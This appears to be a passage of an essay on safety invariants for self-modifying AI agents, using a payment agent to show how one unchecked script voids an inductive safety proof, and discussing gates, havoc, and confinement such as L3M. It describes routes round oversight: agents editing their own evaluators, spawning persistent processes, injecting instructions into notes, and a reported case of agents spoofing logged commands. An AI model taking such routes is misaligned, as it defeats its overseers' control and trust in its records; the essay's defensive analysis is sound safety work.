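# Self-modifying agents that run unchecked code, and how one unverified step can void a safety invariant

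## Self-modifying agents, safety invariants and unchecked code

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts on the world and can also change the program, data or tools that determine its later behaviour. It may rewrite a few lines of its own code or replace all of it with a different program. Either way, a test of the agent before the change is weak evidence about how it will behave afterwards. One remedy is to find a condition that holds at the start, called a safety invariant, and prove that every change the agent makes keeps it true. Such a proof can cover any number of rewrites, including unforeseen ones, but it requires something to check every change. Many agents write and run code as part of their ordinary work, and nobody checks most of it.

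Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software once its internal search procedure has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which can approve further ones in a repeating pattern. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since taken up the problem for agents that maximise expected utility. The agents in these three works are mathematical objects, but working ones arrived with language models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists several: Gödel Agent, which modifies its own logic while it runs; the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, coding agents that rewrite their own code bases; and Live-SWE-agent, which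 starts with only a command line and writes new tools as it solves a task. These systems do not require a proof before they change themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that the practical descendants of Schmidhuber's machine judge a change by statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

The literature on invariants in self-modifying systems seems thin. The forum question *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?* mentions a 1995 paper on self-modifying nets, an extension of a standard diagram language for processes, which had four citations. The reply pointed to the tiling work and little else. However, a forum thread is not a literature search, and the neighbouring field of checking ordinary programs is large and mature.

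### An agent with a state

For example, an agent might pay a company's suppliers by reading invoices, working out what the company owes and sending payment orders to a bank. It must never pay more than 100 units in one payment. The agent may rewrite its own payment program, for instance to handle a new kind of invoice. A checking procedure, called the gate, examines each rewrite before the agent installs it.

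Whatever sits in the agent's memory at a given moment is its state. It helps to divide the state into four parts.

| Part | Symbol | In the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | P | the payment program, which turns an invoice into a payment order |
| Data | D | the supplier list, the ledger, and the language model that reads the invoices |
| Gate | G | the procedure that accepts or rejects a new payment program |
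| Scratch memory | M | drafts, half-finished sums, temporary files |

A step takes the agent from one state to the next. In an ordinary step, the agent runs P on an invoice, pays it, and updates the ledger. In a rewriting step, it submits a new payment program P′ to G, and P′ replaces P only if G accepts it. Neither kind of step alters G.

Schmidhuber writes the general case as s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)), where F is a fixed rule, standing for the hardware, that determines the state at time t from the previous state and the previous condition of the environment. In his set-up, the software is a stretch of bits within s, so an instruction that writes to memory can also overwrite the software unless something prevents it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, go further and treat the whole agent, model and code together, as one finite string of bits that a single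 number can encode. On this view, the borders in the table only help the human reader and don't exist in the machine unless an engineer builds them.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification precisely but narrowly. In its model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. Usually the named policy is the current one, and no self-modification takes place. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer counts as self-modifying, as does a program that edits its source code, because both change their future policy. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a learning algorithm that updates its estimates from experience still follows one fixed rule for turning a history into an action.

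That is too narrow for a safety proof. Suppose the payment program reads its ceiling from a file in D. If the agent changes the entry from 100 to 10,000, the text of P stays the same, but the next payment may be a hundred times too large. So self-modification has to cover any change an agent makes to the program, data or tools that determine its later behaviour, including its replacement by another program. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses a similar description, "components that govern its own learning and decision-making", and includes among them the layer that decides which self-edits to accept. In the payment agent that layer is G, a program in memory like any other, so the table has a row for it.

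### The model and the code around it

Most current systems change the ordinary software around the language model and leave the model's weights, the numbers set by earlier training, fixed. This software, usually called the harness, feeds the model text, carries out the commands it produces and keeps its notes. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, tools, memory, verification rules and permission policies as parts of the harness, and in its experiments a model with fixed weights proposes edits to its own harness. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) also describes agents that keep their weights frozen and carry their state in the harness. Other systems change both the harness and the weights. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that proposes harness edits on the outcomes of those edits, and *SIA* (2026) follows a phase of harness edits with a phase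 of weight updates.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model's weights are frozen. By changing only the harness, Zhang and colleagues raised the pass rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 from 40.5% to 61.9% on a set of tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model never saw records of these tasks when proposing edits, but the rule for accepting edits used scores on them, so some of the gain may be selection. Even so, the final agent is rather different from the original.

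More practically, the distinction matters to a gate because a harness edit is mostly text and code, which a checker can go through line by line. A weight update changes many numbers at once, and nobody can tell from them whether the model will now read an invoice for 90 units as one for 9,000. The payment agent can avoid this problem if P caps every amount at 100 after the model has read the invoice, because the cap then works whatever the model outputs. But the cap is part of the harness, which the agent is allowed to edit.

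### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

Suppose a better payment program is available. The agent can edit the file that holds the old one. It can also leave the file alone, write a complete new agent, give it the bank credentials and shut itself down. Or it can start a program on a rented server, forward every invoice there, and send the bank whatever amount comes back. An engineer would call these an update, a replacement and a call to an outside service, but in each case a different program now sets the amounts paid from the bank account. All three therefore count as self-modification, and the program that acts afterwards is the successor, whether it is a changed copy of the old agent or something new.

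In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same stuff. Such an agent's future self is one more piece of the environment, which its present actions can shape well or badly. They see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The same follows from the formalism of Everitt and colleagues, in which the second half of an action specifies the policy that will act next but not where that policy came from.

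The routes are not equivalent in every respect. If the old agent keeps running beside the new one, two programs can make payments, and the rule has to hold for both. Editing a file requires write permission, while renting a server requires money and a network connection, and these differences matter a great deal to anyone trying to close a route. But a proof of safety has to cover every open route, and a gate that examines only changes to the payment file covers just one. The rule therefore has to restrict payments leaving the account rather than the code in a particular file.

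### Property, invariant and gate

A safety property is a statement that some specified bad thing never happens. Here, the property is that no payment ever exceeds 100 units, so a single payment of 101 violates it. An agent that pays nobody satisfies the property, so satisfying it does not guarantee that an agent is useful.

One might hope to maintain the property by confirming after each step that no payment so far has been too large. That doesn't work. A minute ago the agent may have installed a program that will pay 5,000 on the next invoice, and until that invoice arrives the record is spotless. The proof needs a condition on what is in memory now. For the payment agent the following will do:

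*I(s): whatever the invoice, and whatever D and M contain, P orders a payment of at most 100 units; and G accepts only programs of which the same is true.*

To prove the safety property from I, one must show that I holds in the starting state s₀, that I(s′) holds whenever I(s) holds and an allowed step leads from s to s′, and that no step from a state where I holds makes a payment above 100. A condition that every allowed step preserves is called inductive. A safety invariant is a condition that is true at the start and after every step, and that implies the safety property. The proof needs the clause about G because, without it, a state with a well-behaved P and a broken G would satisfy the condition, and the next rewrite could install anything.

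Engineers sometimes use the word "invariant" more loosely. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports that a system's original safety conditions still held when its developers re-ran their invariant checkers at each of six successive releases, the last of which added gated self-improvement. Such a check can find a condition that has failed by the time of a release, while an inductive proof is meant to rule out failure at any step between releases.

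The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects code before it may run or be installed. Moser and colleagues define it as a function V(p, q) that takes the current agent p and a candidate q, always finishes, and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The same terms can be applied to safety, where a sound gate never accepts code that violates the invariant and a complete gate never rejects code that would preserve it. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, so neither property is much use without some of the other.

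More useful gates fall in between. Suppose payment programs are written in a very simple language, and G accepts a program only if its one instruction to the bank comes right after a line that reduces any amount above 100 to 100. This gate is sound but not complete, because it also rejects programs that lack the line but could never pay more than 100. If G instead runs the new program on fifty sample invoices and accepts it when every payment stays within the limit, most of its decisions may well be right. But the gate is not sound, because it would accept a program that pays 5,000 only to a supplier missing from the samples. The safety proof requires only soundness, though an incomplete gate makes the agent miss some good rewrites.

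Gates in working systems are closer to the fifty invoices example. *Masked Erosion* (2026) singles out the acceptance step as the common feature of Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems. The gate in *Self-Harness* accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. This is a sensible test of whether an edit helps, but it doesn't show that any particular bad thing will never happen.

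### The helper script

One morning 400 invoices arrive in an unfamiliar format. The payment agent writes a twenty-line script to convert them, runs it, and deletes it a minute later. The script never goes through the gate because it isn't a payment program and the agent doesn't propose to install it.

Running the script is an unchecked step, because no person or tool has shown that its code preserves the invariant. An unchecked step can be harmless, and this script very likely converts 400 invoices and does nothing else. But the proof covers only payments by the installed program and rewrites that the gate has accepted. Running the script is neither, so the proof does not show that the invariant still holds afterwards.

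The script is a realistic addition. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes shell commands and file edits as standard ways for a language-model agent to act, and a shell command can start any program on the machine. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a research agent, the Infinity Machine, that combines checked self-modification with unchecked code. Any change to its prompts, tools, skills or memory must pass a gate, which compares scores on two sets of tasks and rejects edits that touch more than 12 files or candidates that cost more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current version. The agents that do the research also write and run their own search code for up to an hour at a time, and that code goes through no such gate.

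Ganesan keeps the two apart. The gate and the scoring programs belong to a kernel that the agents cannot write to, and the search code runs in sandboxes, closed-off environments that contain none of the kernel's files. The payment agent has no such separation. Its script runs with the agent's own permissions, on the machine whose memory holds P, D and G.

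## How one unchecked step breaks a proof of safety

The proof that the payment agent never pays more than 100 units uses induction over steps. It relies on three facts about the invariant I: it holds in the starting state s₀ (the start condition), every allowed step preserves it (the step condition), and no allowed step from a state where it holds makes a payment above 100 units (the safety condition).

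I holds in s₀ by the start condition. It then holds in s₁ by the step condition, therefore in s₂, and so on for as long as the agent runs. The safety condition turns this into a statement about payments. The proof covers any number of unforeseen rewrites because the step condition applies to each one separately. In *Understanding IC3*, a paper on an algorithm that searches for such proofs automatically, Bradley calls the start and step conditions initiation and consecution. The University of Waterloo's *Unbounded Model Checking* slides define the safety condition as no overlap between the invariant and the bad states, which is equivalent if the agent's state includes a record of its latest payment.

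The step condition must hold for every action the agent can take. If one action is unchecked, the proof does not establish that every state reachable from s₀ is safe.

### A true statement that induction cannot prove

A statement can be true in every state the agent ever reaches and still fail the step condition. In a small example from Bradley, x and y both start at 1, and every step adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. Both numbers only grow, so y never drops below 1. But induction fails if it assumes only that y is at least 1, because that is also true when x = −1 and y = 1, and one step from there gives y = 0. That state never occurs, but the statement doesn't rule it out. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The proof works with the stronger statement that y is at least 1 and x is at least 0, because every step preserves the two together.

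"The current program never pays over 100" has the same defect. It is also true when a safe program sits beside a switched-off gate, and the next rewrite could then install anything. That is why the invariant has a clause about the gate. Spelled out, and with a further clause to stop installations from going around the gate, it reads:

*The current program never pays over 100; the gate is on and unaltered; and every installation passes through the gate.*

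This version is inductive. An ordinary payment changes neither the program nor the gate. A rewriting step sends the new program through the gate, which is still the one the engineers proved sound before the start, so the new program never pays over 100 either. On a real machine, the clause about installations depends on file permissions and start-up settings, which are stored in memory with everything else.

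The difficulty of the proof depends on what the payment program can write to. If it cannot write to the gate, one can first prove that the gate stays on and unaltered, then use this to prove that the program stays safe. If it can, neither clause can be proved alone, because a bad program could switch off the gate, and a missing gate could let in a bad program. The gate must then also reject any program that writes to the gate, and the two clauses must be proved together by induction. Bradley gives a numerical example in which each step replaces both x and y with their sum. Neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" passes the step condition alone, but the two together do.

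### Four states

A small model shows what an unchecked step does to this proof. Let the program be either safe or unsafe, and the gate either on or off. A gate that someone has altered to accept anything counts as off. Assume that an unsafe program overpays but leaves the gate alone, and that every installation goes through the gate, whatever state it is in.

| Program | Gate | Where one checked step can lead |
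|---|---|---|
| safe | on | safe program, gate on |
| unsafe | on | unsafe program, gate on; or safe program, gate on |
| safe | off | either program, gate off |
| unsafe | off | either program, gate off |

The agent starts in the top row. If every step is checked, it stays in that row however long it runs, because payments change nothing in this model and the gate rejects unsafe programs. The agent can therefore reach only one of the four states.

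If a single unchecked write can put anything into the program and the gate, the agent may be in any of the four states immediately afterwards, including the one it started from. If the program is unsafe but the gate works, the agent returns to the top row the next time it installs a program, though it may overpay before then. Once the gate is off, no sequence of checked steps returns the agent to the top row, because rewriting steps replace only the program, never the gate.

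### Havoc

People who verify ordinary programs often have to reason about code that they cannot see or do not want to analyse, and they have a standard notation for it. *Boogie* (Barnett, Chang and colleagues, 2006) describes a program verifier whose intermediate language has a command, `havoc`, that assigns an arbitrary value to each variable in a list. Donaldson explains to his students in *Static Program Verification (ctd.)* that the command makes sense only when analysing a program, not when running it, and that it stands for more behaviour than the real code has. In his example, he sets x to 5 and then applies `havoc` to x. After that, x may still equal 5, but the verifier can prove neither that it does nor that it doesn't.

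A `havoc` statement also limits the damage, since it leaves every variable outside its list unchanged, as lecture slides from EPFL spell out. This makes it a good formal picture of the helper script. Let W be the script's write set, that is, everything the script is able to alter while it runs. For the purposes of the proof, running the script is `havoc W`, and the invariant survives if

I(s) implies I(s[W := w]) for every possible w,

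where s[W := w] is the state s with the contents of W replaced by w. The easiest way to meet this condition is to have an invariant that does not depend on W at all.

An unjustified assumption can also make a proof of safety miss the harm a script does. Besides `havoc`, Boogie has the commands `assert`, for conditions the verifier must prove, and `assume`, for conditions it may take for granted. To model the creation of an object, for instance, Barnett and colleagues apply `havoc` to its address and then assume that the address is not null, has the right type and was not already in use. This assumption is justified because the programming language guarantees it. When an assumed condition is false, the verifier drops all later obligations for that run. If one wrote "`havoc` the program and the gate, then assume that the script did no harm", the proof would therefore go through without covering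 the runs in which the script did harm. A real test that stops the agent whenever the program or the gate has changed would justify assuming that the script did no harm.

The correctness proof of the seL4 kernel uses this kind of model. The kernel is the small core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took some 11 person-years. As Klein and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), they established the kernel's invariants by proving that every possible transition of the system preserves them. Those transitions include whatever the unchecked programs running on top of the kernel do. According to Daum, Billing and Klein, in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*, the original proof treated all such programs as one and let them make arbitrary changes to the processor's current registers and to all the memory the kernel had assigned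 to them. The invariants still hold because the kernel's own data are stored elsewhere.

Daum and colleagues then wanted a more realistic write set, based on the tables that the hardware consults when a program accesses memory. The old proof no longer held, so they had to show that the memory a program can access through these tables always lies within the regions that the kernel has assigned to user code. The limit on what unchecked code can write must therefore also be proved, because a proof that assumes the wrong limit does not show that the real system is safe.

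### Where the script might write

What the script can do to the proof depends, then, on W. Four cases cover the possibilities that matter for the payment agent.

| What the script can alter | The invariant afterwards | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch memory that nothing trusts | still true | none needed |
| The payment program | unknown | the gate re-checks the program before the next payment |
| The gate | unknown | only from outside the agent |
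| The outside world | may be true, but this no longer settles the matter | none for payments already made |

The script is supposed to write the 400 converted invoices to scratch memory. They may contain nonsense, but a safe payment program caps every amount at 100 whatever scratch memory contains, so the invariant still holds. The agent may still pay 90 units to the wrong supplier, which is a real fault but not one this safety property forbids. This argument depends on nothing trusting the contents of scratch memory. If the gate kept its list of accepted programs there, the script could add a program to the list.

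If the script can alter the payment program but not the gate, the damage is easy to repair in time. The gate checks the program currently in memory, and if the program fails, the agent restores a saved copy of the last accepted version. Something other than the payment program has to start this check, since an altered program might skip it, and the saved copy has to be out of the script's reach. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes a system that waits for the verdict on its new version from one that starts acting at once. A system that acts at once always runs uncertified for at least as long as the check takes. If the check takes ten minutes and the agent pays one invoice a minute, about ten payments go out under an unchecked program.

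Damage to the gate is worse because the agent has only the gate to check it with, and an altered gate may accept anything, including itself. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that the part of a system that does the modifying must stay unmodified at least during the change. Once a system can edit its own evaluators, "the criterion by which replacement is judged may itself become replaceable". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for programs that can rewrite all of their own source. An invariant written into that source has only soft protection, because the program can also rewrite the evaluator that would veto a change. Unconditional protection requires a boundary the program cannot write to. An internal gate still works as long as every write passes through it, as the top row of the four-state table shows, but the first write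 that bypasses it may disable the gate.

The loss of control can also happen gradually. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. Each edit may look minor, and no single edit need reveal the full loss of control. But if the test is part of the gate, the clause "the gate is on and unaltered" is false after the first edit, long before anything visibly goes wrong. A monitor that checked only the current program would not detect the change.

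Sometimes engineers want to change the gate, for example because it rejects too many good programs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open research problem how verification should respond when an update changes the evidence used to accept later updates. It suggests running the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference on the same set of frozen candidates. With a payment gate, this would reveal that the new version accepts a program that pays 5,000, if the candidates include one. The test is useful, but a sample of candidates cannot prove that the new gate is sound, and the protected reference must be stored where the agent can't reach it.

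The script also runs with the agent's permissions, so it could send the bank a payment order for 5,000 units directly. Restoring the agent's memory would not bring the money back, and the safety property that no payment *ever* exceeds 100 would remain false however well the agent behaved afterwards. Or the script could start another program on a rented server with a copy of the bank credentials. That program could keep making payments even if an inspector found every file on the agent's machine in order. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects within its recovery model, and recommends authorisation and physical or spending limits for consequential actions. In this example, the bank could refuse any order above 100. That limit would hold whatever the script did to the agent's memory, provided the agent's credentials could not be used to change the limit.

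### A lost guarantee and an unsafe agent

The helper script most likely converts its invoices and alters nothing else, so running it can void the guarantee without making the agent unsafe. The guarantee is void as soon as the script starts if its write set includes the program or the gate, because the proof then has to allow for every value they might have taken. The agent becomes unsafe only if the script actually does damage, and the proof gives no information about how likely that is.

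A failed proof by induction is no evidence that a system violates its safety condition. The lecture slides *Incremental Inductive Verification* (2020) stress that being inductive is sufficient but not necessary for a condition to always hold, since the states that satisfy the condition may include many that the system never reaches. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification, but adds that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe.

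By the result in the Waterloo slides, a system is safe *if and only if* a suitable inductive invariant exists. So if this particular script is harmless and everything else is in order, some invariant proves that the agent and script together are safe. But nobody has found that proof. To find it, someone would have to examine the script, and then running it would no longer be an unchecked step. `Havoc` models the lack of examination by replacing the real script with one that might do anything within its write set. A proof about today's script would also be of little help, because the agent will write a different one tomorrow.

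Losing the guarantee matters because the proof covered even rewrites that nobody had foreseen. After the unchecked step, confidence in the agent depends on a separate judgement about each script, with some chance of error each time.

### Restarting the proof from outside

Engineers can restore the guarantee if they stop the agent after the script has finished, inspect the program, the gate and the start-up settings, and find that the invariant holds. The induction can then start again from this state, sₖ, instead of s₀, and it covers every checked step from there on. It does not cover anything the script did before then. If the script sent a payment of 5,000 and then cleaned up its changes, the engineers would still find nothing wrong with sₖ.

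If the engineers know the script's write set W for certain, they need to recheck only the clauses that depend on something in W. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* proposes a similar approach, in which a system's verification records which permissions, evidence and components each assessment relies on, so that a later edit triggers a check of the assumptions it affects. Without a firm bound on W, the engineers have to inspect the whole state.

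Such an inspection requires that the inspecting program, and everything it uses to read the agent's memory, be outside the script's reach. The agent has to stay stopped until the inspection is over, and no background process left by the script may run in the meantime. The inspectors also cannot rely on the agent's log to learn what the script did. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports an independent investigation of agents under evaluation that had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they actually ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained spoofed passages, always on a small scale. The agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators established no case in which this had worked.

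The inspectors also need a way to tell whether the program and the gate are good. The simplest is to keep copies of the accepted versions out of the agent's reach, compare them byte by byte with what is in memory, and restore them if anything differs. This is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar program could ever pay more than 100. Ganesan's research agent has what this requires. Its sandboxes keep the kernel out of the agents' reach and contain no credentials, and the operator can roll back every generation of the system.

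However, a checker that is out of the agent's reach can still be wrong. Ganesan reports that two of the hidden test sets stayed exploitable for a full iteration because of the operator's mistakes in the programs that verify solutions. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, lists further ways a proof can fail in practice: the formal description may not match reality, the people who run the verification may make mistakes, and the proof-checking software may have bugs. He concludes that testing and run-time checks remain necessary even where proofs are available. Restarting the induction therefore restores the agent's original guarantee, including any flaws in it.

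In these examples, people built the outside checker and decide when to use it. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it is still an open question whether a self-modifying loop could preserve a safety property over many cycles with no human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

### Safety that passes to every descendant

So far the agent has kept its gate and replaced only its payment program. If it can replace itself entirely, each successor has its own gate, and a safe agent must not hand over to a successor whose gate is too lax. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a toy model of this. Someone either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate,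 every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a *loser*.

A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts some program that refuses chocolate, and in three if it accepts a program that accepts such a program. Each step is a move from a program to its successor, not a step of computation. A winner is a program that cannot lose in any number of steps.

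So X is a winner exactly when it says yes to chocolate and accepts only winners. The payment agent's invariant has the same structure, with the payment limit in place of chocolate and the gate in place of the choice of successors. A program that always says yes to chocolate but accepts every successor answers correctly itself, just as an agent running a safe program with the gate off keeps its payments within the limit. But the program is a loser in two steps, because it would accept a program that refuses chocolate.

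Some winners are easy to write. A program can say yes to chocolate and refuse all successors, or accept only exact copies of itself. According to the post, refusing all successors is too restrictive, and accepting only exact copies is too sensitive to implementation details, because the program would reject a successor that differed only in a variable name. A more useful winner would accept any program it could prove to be a winner, but this runs into a logical problem.

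The definition counts every program that X *would* accept, whether or not anyone offers it. An agent that runs arbitrary code with permission to overwrite its own program in effect accepts every possible successor. It is therefore a loser by this definition from the start, even if every script it runs is harmless and all its descendants keep saying yes to chocolate.

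## What unchecked code can change, and when running it is harmless

The helper script that converted 400 invoices threatened the proof because it ran with all of the payment agent's permissions, though it needed hardly any of them. If it had only been able to read 400 files and write 400 others, it would still have been unchecked, but it might have had no way to make the invariant false. That depends on whether it could use any of the four routes by which a running program can affect what an agent does later.

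### Four routes from a running program to the invariant

Unchecked code can change an agent most directly by writing to its files. Protecting the files that hold the payment program and the gate is not enough, because a program's behaviour also depends on whatever runs it. The forum post *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* gives two examples. BPF lets ordinary users' code run inside the Linux kernel, and Cassette.jl injects new behaviour into the compiler of the Julia language. Both work on existing software whose developers never planned for them. If a script changed the payment program's behaviour in this way, a byte-by-byte comparison of the program with its saved copy would find no difference.

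A script can also leave the agent's files unchanged and start another program that acts in the agent's place. By adding one line to the machine's scheduler, it can have that program start at midnight, long after the script has ended and someone has checked the list of running processes. The new program can do harm only if it has access to the resources it needs, such as the bank credentials and a network connection, both of which it needs to make a payment.

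A third route is through data that the agent interprets as instructions. For an agent built on a language model, that can be any text the model reads. If a script adds a line to the agent's notes saying that the finance director has lifted the payment limit, the model may well act on it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a reported vulnerability of this kind in the code editor Cursor, where an integration gave the agent access to a database. Text from users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands, so it could take effect with the agent's authority. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) frames the general question as whether earlier information is still legitimate in its later role. A supplier's remark is legitimate as part of an invoice, but if a script moves it word for word into the folder of standing instructions, it may change the agent's behaviour.

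Finally, unchecked code can affect the agent through the result it returns. The agent can't close this route completely, because code isn't worth running if nothing uses its result. Some wrong results are harmless, such as a misread amount that the payment program then caps. But if the script tests a new payment program, and the gate installs that program whenever the script reports success, the script's result determines what the agent installs. Ganesan's research agent avoids this because its kernel scores every solution in a separate sandbox and doesn't rely on the agents' reports of what they ran. In the `havoc` model, the result is another variable in the script's write set, so the invariant must hold for every value the result could take.

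### An agent that may not modify itself

An agent that never modifies itself might avoid the whole problem. Arbital, a reference site about AI safety, describes such a design on its page *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*. The builders use only algorithms that people understand, and get their advantage from something like a very large cluster of computers. They monitor the system continuously and don't let it improve itself. Several hard problems would then become much simpler, including how to keep a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself. The design gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is.

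The page argues that intending to build such an agent is not enough. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how brains do it, so they built calculators from the objects around them. An agent that would prefer to think very differently from how it does might do something similar, and even constant supervision could miss some cases. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile means of acting on it can in principle modify itself. The payment agent with a write-protected payment program could still write a new invoice reader in scratch memory and consult it for every payment.

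A comment on *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* argues that, in computer security terms, self-modification is a special case of running arbitrary code, since the modified agent is just another program that happens to resemble the old one. An agent forbidden to edit itself could run the modified copy on a rented server or exploit a security vulnerability. According to the comment, researchers have thoroughly studied how to prevent arbitrary code from running, and have mostly found that it is very hard.

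This is a good argument against protecting only the agent's source file, but it does not show that running arbitrary code always amounts to self-modification. Code on a web page can perform any calculation inside a browser, and could even simulate a different browser, but it leaves the real one unchanged if it can neither start processes nor write to the disk. Similarly, a script that turns 400 invoices into 400 strings might compute the complete behaviour of a rival agent while running, without affecting the payments.

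The reply works only while something other than the script controls the script's input and how its output is used. If the payment agent pays whatever amounts the simulated rival returns, the rival is in effect the agent's successor, even though nobody has changed a file or opened a connection. People can also be part of the output channel, since a web page can persuade a reader to download and run a program.

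Some people question whether self-modification is a useful category. One commenter on Arbital's page sees no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that design other AI systems. The reply there is that the difference lies in human understanding. A neural network in training improves itself in a sense, but people still know what algorithm they are running. Another commenter asks how to classify an agent that keeps replacing the features it learns from with better ones, and no one on the page answers. In the thread on rewriting source code, someone says that learning changes an agent too, and that designers could probably switch off deeper self-modification but can hardly do without learning. Wherever one draws the line, an agent that is not allowed to modify itself is still open to the same four routes if its notes, scripts and results can all alter its payments.

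### Text that becomes an agent when someone runs it

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story in which only the last of these routes is open at first. The system is a text predictor that can only return text. It has no goals of its own and no memory between calls, and each call is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it returns a short script. The script would prompt the same model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code that carries out each idea, and run that code.

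In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the owner reads the script and decides not to run it, and nothing happens. Veedrac then imagines what would follow if the owner did run it. The code might crash or place a large number of orders. But one call might return a new version of the parent script that keeps track of the time left and of its own parts. More copies follow. One branch starts storing its results in a database and shuts the others down, and by then the scripts form a self-improving agent. The branch can shut the others down because, as Veedrac explains in a comment, all the scripts run with the same permissions.

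Throughout, the model's weights stay the same and the model only predicts text. A proof that it does nothing else would remain valid, but it wouldn't cover what people and machines do with the text. Veedrac's explanation doesn't require a hidden motive. Training had made the model give good answers, and a script that keeps calling a capable model is a good answer to the question. One commenter adds that the second system doesn't have to inherit the goals of the first.

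Richard Ngo, another commenter, objects that the post reads more like a story than an argument. That seems fair about the runaway growth, which depends on how able the model is. The first step is much less speculative. Running the script turns a source of text into something that acts, and this is now ordinary practice. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant harness design as a loop that passes the model's actions to its tools and the results back to the model. Veedrac wants readers to conclude more than that they should never run a model's code. Code lets text affect the world quickly and precisely, but text also affects the world when people follow the advice in it.

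### Confinement

Nobody will check every script, so engineers can restrict what scripts write and return. A detailed recent example is L3M, an agent runtime that Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon. It is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Each agent has a grant, a record of its permissions that it cannot edit. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission, such as a set of directories the agent may write to or a list of hosts it may contact. Every operation on a file, a process or the network takes a token as an argument, and code that tries to forge one does not compile.

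This deals directly with the first two routes. The grant lies outside the directories the agent can write to, and when an agent starts another, the grant it gives cannot exceed its own. The third route stays partly open, because an agent can edit its own copy of the instructions at the top of its prompt, and a hostile file may lead the model to try something foolish. But Eisenach and colleagues write that text can change what the model tries to do, "but not what it may do".

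L3M agents can also write new tools for themselves. The runtime accepts a new tool only if it declares which kinds of effect it uses and the agent already holds tokens for them. So a new tool never has more authority than the agent that wrote it.

For the payment agent, that limit would be too loose, because the agent's own authority includes the bank credentials, and the script must have less authority than the agent. To convert invoices, the script needs permission only to read 400 files and write to one empty directory. Suppose it has no other permissions, so it can't use the network or credentials, or leave a process running after it ends. If nothing reads instructions from the directory, and the payment program is safe whatever files it finds there, the invariant holds whatever the script's twenty lines contain. Even a script that never finishes can't violate it, because an agent that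 pays nobody satisfies the safety property. The gate only has to treat a missing response as a rejection. L3M's runtime follows this rule by treating a risky action as unsafe when the second model asked to review it is unreachable.

Read access also matters. If the script could read the bank credentials, it could hide them in the converted invoices, and the agent might later send them out in the reference line of a payment. An outsider could then order 5,000 units without going through the agent. Eisenach and colleagues similarly warn that in L3M, an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish.

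Confinement removes the need to check every script, but only if the boundary around the scripts holds. L3M's theorems cover individual checks. One proves that a file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's directories, but it covers only the text of the path, so a separate check at run time refuses symbolic links, which are entries inside a directory that point somewhere else. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine a program, and they support this with tests but have not proved it. Nor have they proved that a malicious program cannot affect the machine while the runtime is loading it. Confinement also relies on the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler and a few other programs. It is still worthwhile for an agent that writes a new script every day, although one hole in the boundary exposes the agent to every script it runs.

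### What a few bits can do

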